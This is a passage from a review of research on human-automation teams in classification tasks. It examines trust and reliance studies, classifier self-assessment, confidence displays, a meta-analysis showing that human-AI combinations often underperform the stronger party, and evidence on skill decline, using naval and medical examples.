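Feedback greatly helped participants who had the good aid, because they followed it more. They did so without a measurable increase in trust: ratings were 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose as well, but the results do not support that.

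Participants with the poor aid would have done better on their own. They trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so under the popular explanation, they would have ignored it, but they still gave it some weight. Wiczorek and Meyer considered ignoring it the right policy. In principle, a weak aid with independent errors can still help a little, as the last row shows, but participants did not manage to benefit from it.

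Trust after practice correlated with the team's later sensitivity at 0.32. This is weak evidence that trust improves decisions, because the correlation apparently includes all 80 participants. Those with the better aid trusted it more and performed better, which would produce a correlation even if trust had no effect. Confidence did not predict performance.

Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the idea of teamwork itself is part of the problem. People may feel that they should both use the aid they are given and contribute something themselves. They would then rely partly on the aid and partly on their own judgment, regardless of how able each is. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend forming a team only when the person and the aid use different information or methods, and otherwise giving the task to whichever is more sensitive.

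#### A classifier that knows when it may be wrong

People who can't tell when to overrule a machine might find it easier if the machine showed how confident it was in each answer. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), participants worked with two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. The first measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen label, a common method, though this probability can be high when the label is wrong. The second used a separate neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

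Participants saw an image and the classifier's statement that it did or did not need help. They had five seconds to decide whether to help. If they helped, they typed a label that replaced the classifier's. Afterwards they saw what the classifier would have answered and rated their trust. Each person worked through 50 images with each classifier. The study had two rounds with eight people in each, and the table gives the averages from the first round.

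| Per 50 images | Ordinary confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary interventions | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors that nobody corrected | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Participants trusted the classifier with learned self-assessment about 34% more than the ordinary one, and 52% more in the second round. Trust and decisions both improved here because participants had better information. They also intervened more usefully, correcting more errors while labelling fewer images themselves. Given that the classifier made ten errors in each set of 50 images, it can be inferred that they labelled about 12 images per set with the better classifier and 15 with the ordinary one.

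However, the result is not an example of complementarity. The uncorrected errors account for nearly all of the team's mistakes, so people were almost always right when they typed a label. The pictures were clear images of things such as cats and ships, and a person who labelled all 50 would probably have scored close to 100%. The classifier therefore saved effort but somewhat reduced accuracy. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, which developed the system.

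In the first round, the classifier also adjusted to the participant. It requested help when its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points if the participant ignored a request and rose by five if the participant intervened unasked. This form of mutual dependence could cause serious problems on a ship, because an operator too busy to answer would lower the threshold, and the classifier would request help less often just when more contacts need attention.

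#### Explaining the rule and showing the confidence

Pharmer and colleagues studied two kinds of transparency in a nautical task, in which an aid called Caskade advised participants whether to turn left or right to avoid another ship. Because Caskade recommended actions, the study is only indirectly relevant to classification. In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students that Caskade took into account safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, which generally favour turning right.

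Participants followed 61% of Caskade's correct advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment with a version that ignored the regulations. People may accept an unusual recommendation more readily if they know that the system takes into account the rule it is breaking. But the new version also used a different algorithm, and every group that worked with it received the explanation, so the comparison can't isolate the explanation's effect. The paper is also inconsistent about safety, reporting an improvement over the earlier experiment in one place and no difference in another.

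In the second experiment, half of the 56 participants saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation. The display had no significant effect on how often participants followed the advice (75% with it and 72% without), on the distance they kept from the other ship, or on their trust.

The displayed confidence values may partly explain this. Caskade was right on about 59% of the hard problems, 73% of the moderate ones and all of the easy ones, but its stated confidence was 65–69%, 70–74% and 75–80%, respectively. This made large differences in accuracy look small, and a participant who saw "78%" had no way of knowing that Caskade never made a mistake at that level. Participants also complied less on harder problems, possibly because they had learned from feedback that Caskade made more mistakes there. A better calibrated display might have helped more. *Transparency improves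 the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* also found no gain from showing confidence.

#### Trust and reliance can move separately

The next table compares what the researchers varied in each experiment.

| Experiment | What differed between groups or conditions | Did trust differ? | Did decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhagen and colleagues | Interdependence | Yes, in how far it recovered | Accuracy was not an outcome |
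| Face matching | Participants' existing trust | Yes, by definition | More with high trust, except when the system was wrong |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | Quality of the aid, and feedback | Yes with a better aid, no with feedback | Yes with a better aid, and with feedback on the good aid |
| Warmsley and colleagues | Quality of the machine's self-assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | Confidence display | No | No |

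Only the first row lists a test of interdependence. The other rows list tests of the aid, the information about it or the person, and the operator depends on the machine in much the same way throughout those tests. Their results can guide the choice of an aid, but they can't establish that closer teamwork improves trust.

Trust is also a weak predictor of what people will do. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, trust and compliance correlated at 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance. The paper also describes a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant link between how much individuals trusted an aid and how much they depended on it. Changing an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence. Surveying a ship's crew about trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting how many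 wrong labels they correct.

### Do teams beat their stronger member?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, the combinations performed significantly worse than the better of the two parties alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the stronger party's scores. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

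A human-automation team that performs worse than the machine alone may still be worth having if a person has to make the decision, because the team can outperform the person alone, as in face matching.

Results also differed greatly from the average depending on the task and on whether people or the AI performed better. Teams tended to lose performance in tasks that required a decision, but did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. The combination tended to outperform both people and the AI when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

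Both differences are unfavourable to a team in the naval example, because the task is a decision and the automation is more accurate than the operator. A person who is better than the machine overall may also be better at recognising when to follow it. But this is not guaranteed, since Wiczorek and Meyer's participants did worse with an inferior aid than without one.

Creative work may suit human-AI teams because people and AI can divide it. If an AI drafts a paragraph and a person corrects a fact in it, the final text includes both contributions, whereas in a yes/no classification one answer usually replaces the other. If so, this would support interdependence, with people and machines helping each other at different steps. But the meta-analysis compared different experiments, which also varied in their AI systems and measures of quality, rather than more and less interdependent versions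 of one task.

Caution is also warranted because each experiment contributed three or four results on average, so the 370 results are not independent tests. The comparison also slightly favours the stronger party, because it uses the better of two measured averages. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will make one look better in a small experiment, and the team then has to match that inflated score. This bias matters most when the two are close.

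The search also ended in mid-2023, before the AI systems in some of the experiments described earlier existed. Later results don't clearly show that the gap has closed. In Everett and colleagues' 2026 trial, the language model alone still scored higher than the clinicians who used it, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people would add almost nothing to a 2026 model's fact-checking accuracy. As AI improves, the machine will be stronger than the operator at more tasks, and teams have done worst on tasks of this kind. A team can avoid this problem if the operator has information that the machine lacks, or if the design keeps the operator from overturning the machine's good answers.

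### What happens over months and years?

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, so they can't measure how people at work get used to automation, arrange their day around it and sometimes have to manage without it. But they give some hints about what longer studies could examine.

Pharmer and colleagues note that a high workload may increase compliance without changing trust. Workload tended to fall with automation in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, but automation can also create work. An operator who compares every automated label with their own first answer still has to classify every contact, and then deal with any disagreements.

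Experience with an automated system also changes how people see their own ability. After the aided part of the face-matching experiment, participants were slightly more confident in their ability, and their estimate of how accurate they would be without help rose from 64% to 69%. Both estimates were below the 82% they had scored alone. The experiment did not test them again without the system, so it is unclear whether their skill changed. If people take some of the credit for a machine's correct answers, their confidence could grow while their skill declines.

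The clearest sign of such a decline comes from the 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points after they began using AI routinely. This suggests that an aid might weaken skill even when it leaves the whole task to a person. But the doctors may have come to expect the software to point out growths, and so searched less carefully when it was off. In that case they lost attention rather than ability, and the effect might disappear quickly.

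The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so the decline in adenoma detection could have other explanations. A heavier workload in the later period could have made doctors less thorough, or the patients could have differed. If doctors would find adenomas in 35% of higher-risk patients and 15% of lower-risk ones in both periods, the share of higher-risk patients would have to fall from 67% to 37% to produce the whole decline. A shift that large seems unlikely without a change in who came for examination, but a smaller one could account for part of the decline.

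A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it. Both groups would examine the same set of recorded colonoscopies without AI at the beginning and the end, and again after a few weeks of unaided work. If the lost detections came back within days, the cause was probably attention or habit; otherwise, the doctors would need retraining.

Other evidence suggests that whether skill improves or declines depends on the design. The participants who kept their improvement after losing Cognitive Shadow's mismatch alerts had made every decision themselves before seeing an alert, so they had continued to practise. That experiment was short and used a simple simulation, so it gives a reason to test whether deciding first protects skill over months but does not show that it does.

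How much a decline matters depends on when people have to work alone. If a clinic used AI in 90% of examinations, a loss of six points in the other 10% would lower overall detection by 0.6 points. An improvement of 0.7 points in the aided examinations would offset this. On a warship, however, the unaided contacts may be the most important, because an opponent who jams the radar or damages the ship's computers can choose when the crew must work without automation.

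A crew could measure its skill in regular exercises without automation, using contacts of known identity. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 77% to 71%, a fleet would need results from about 830 contacts before installing the automation and another 830 after. That is too many for one operator to classify in an afternoon, but the fleet could combine results from many operators. It would need to start the exercises before installing the automation, because the crews' earlier skill without it could not be measured afterwards.
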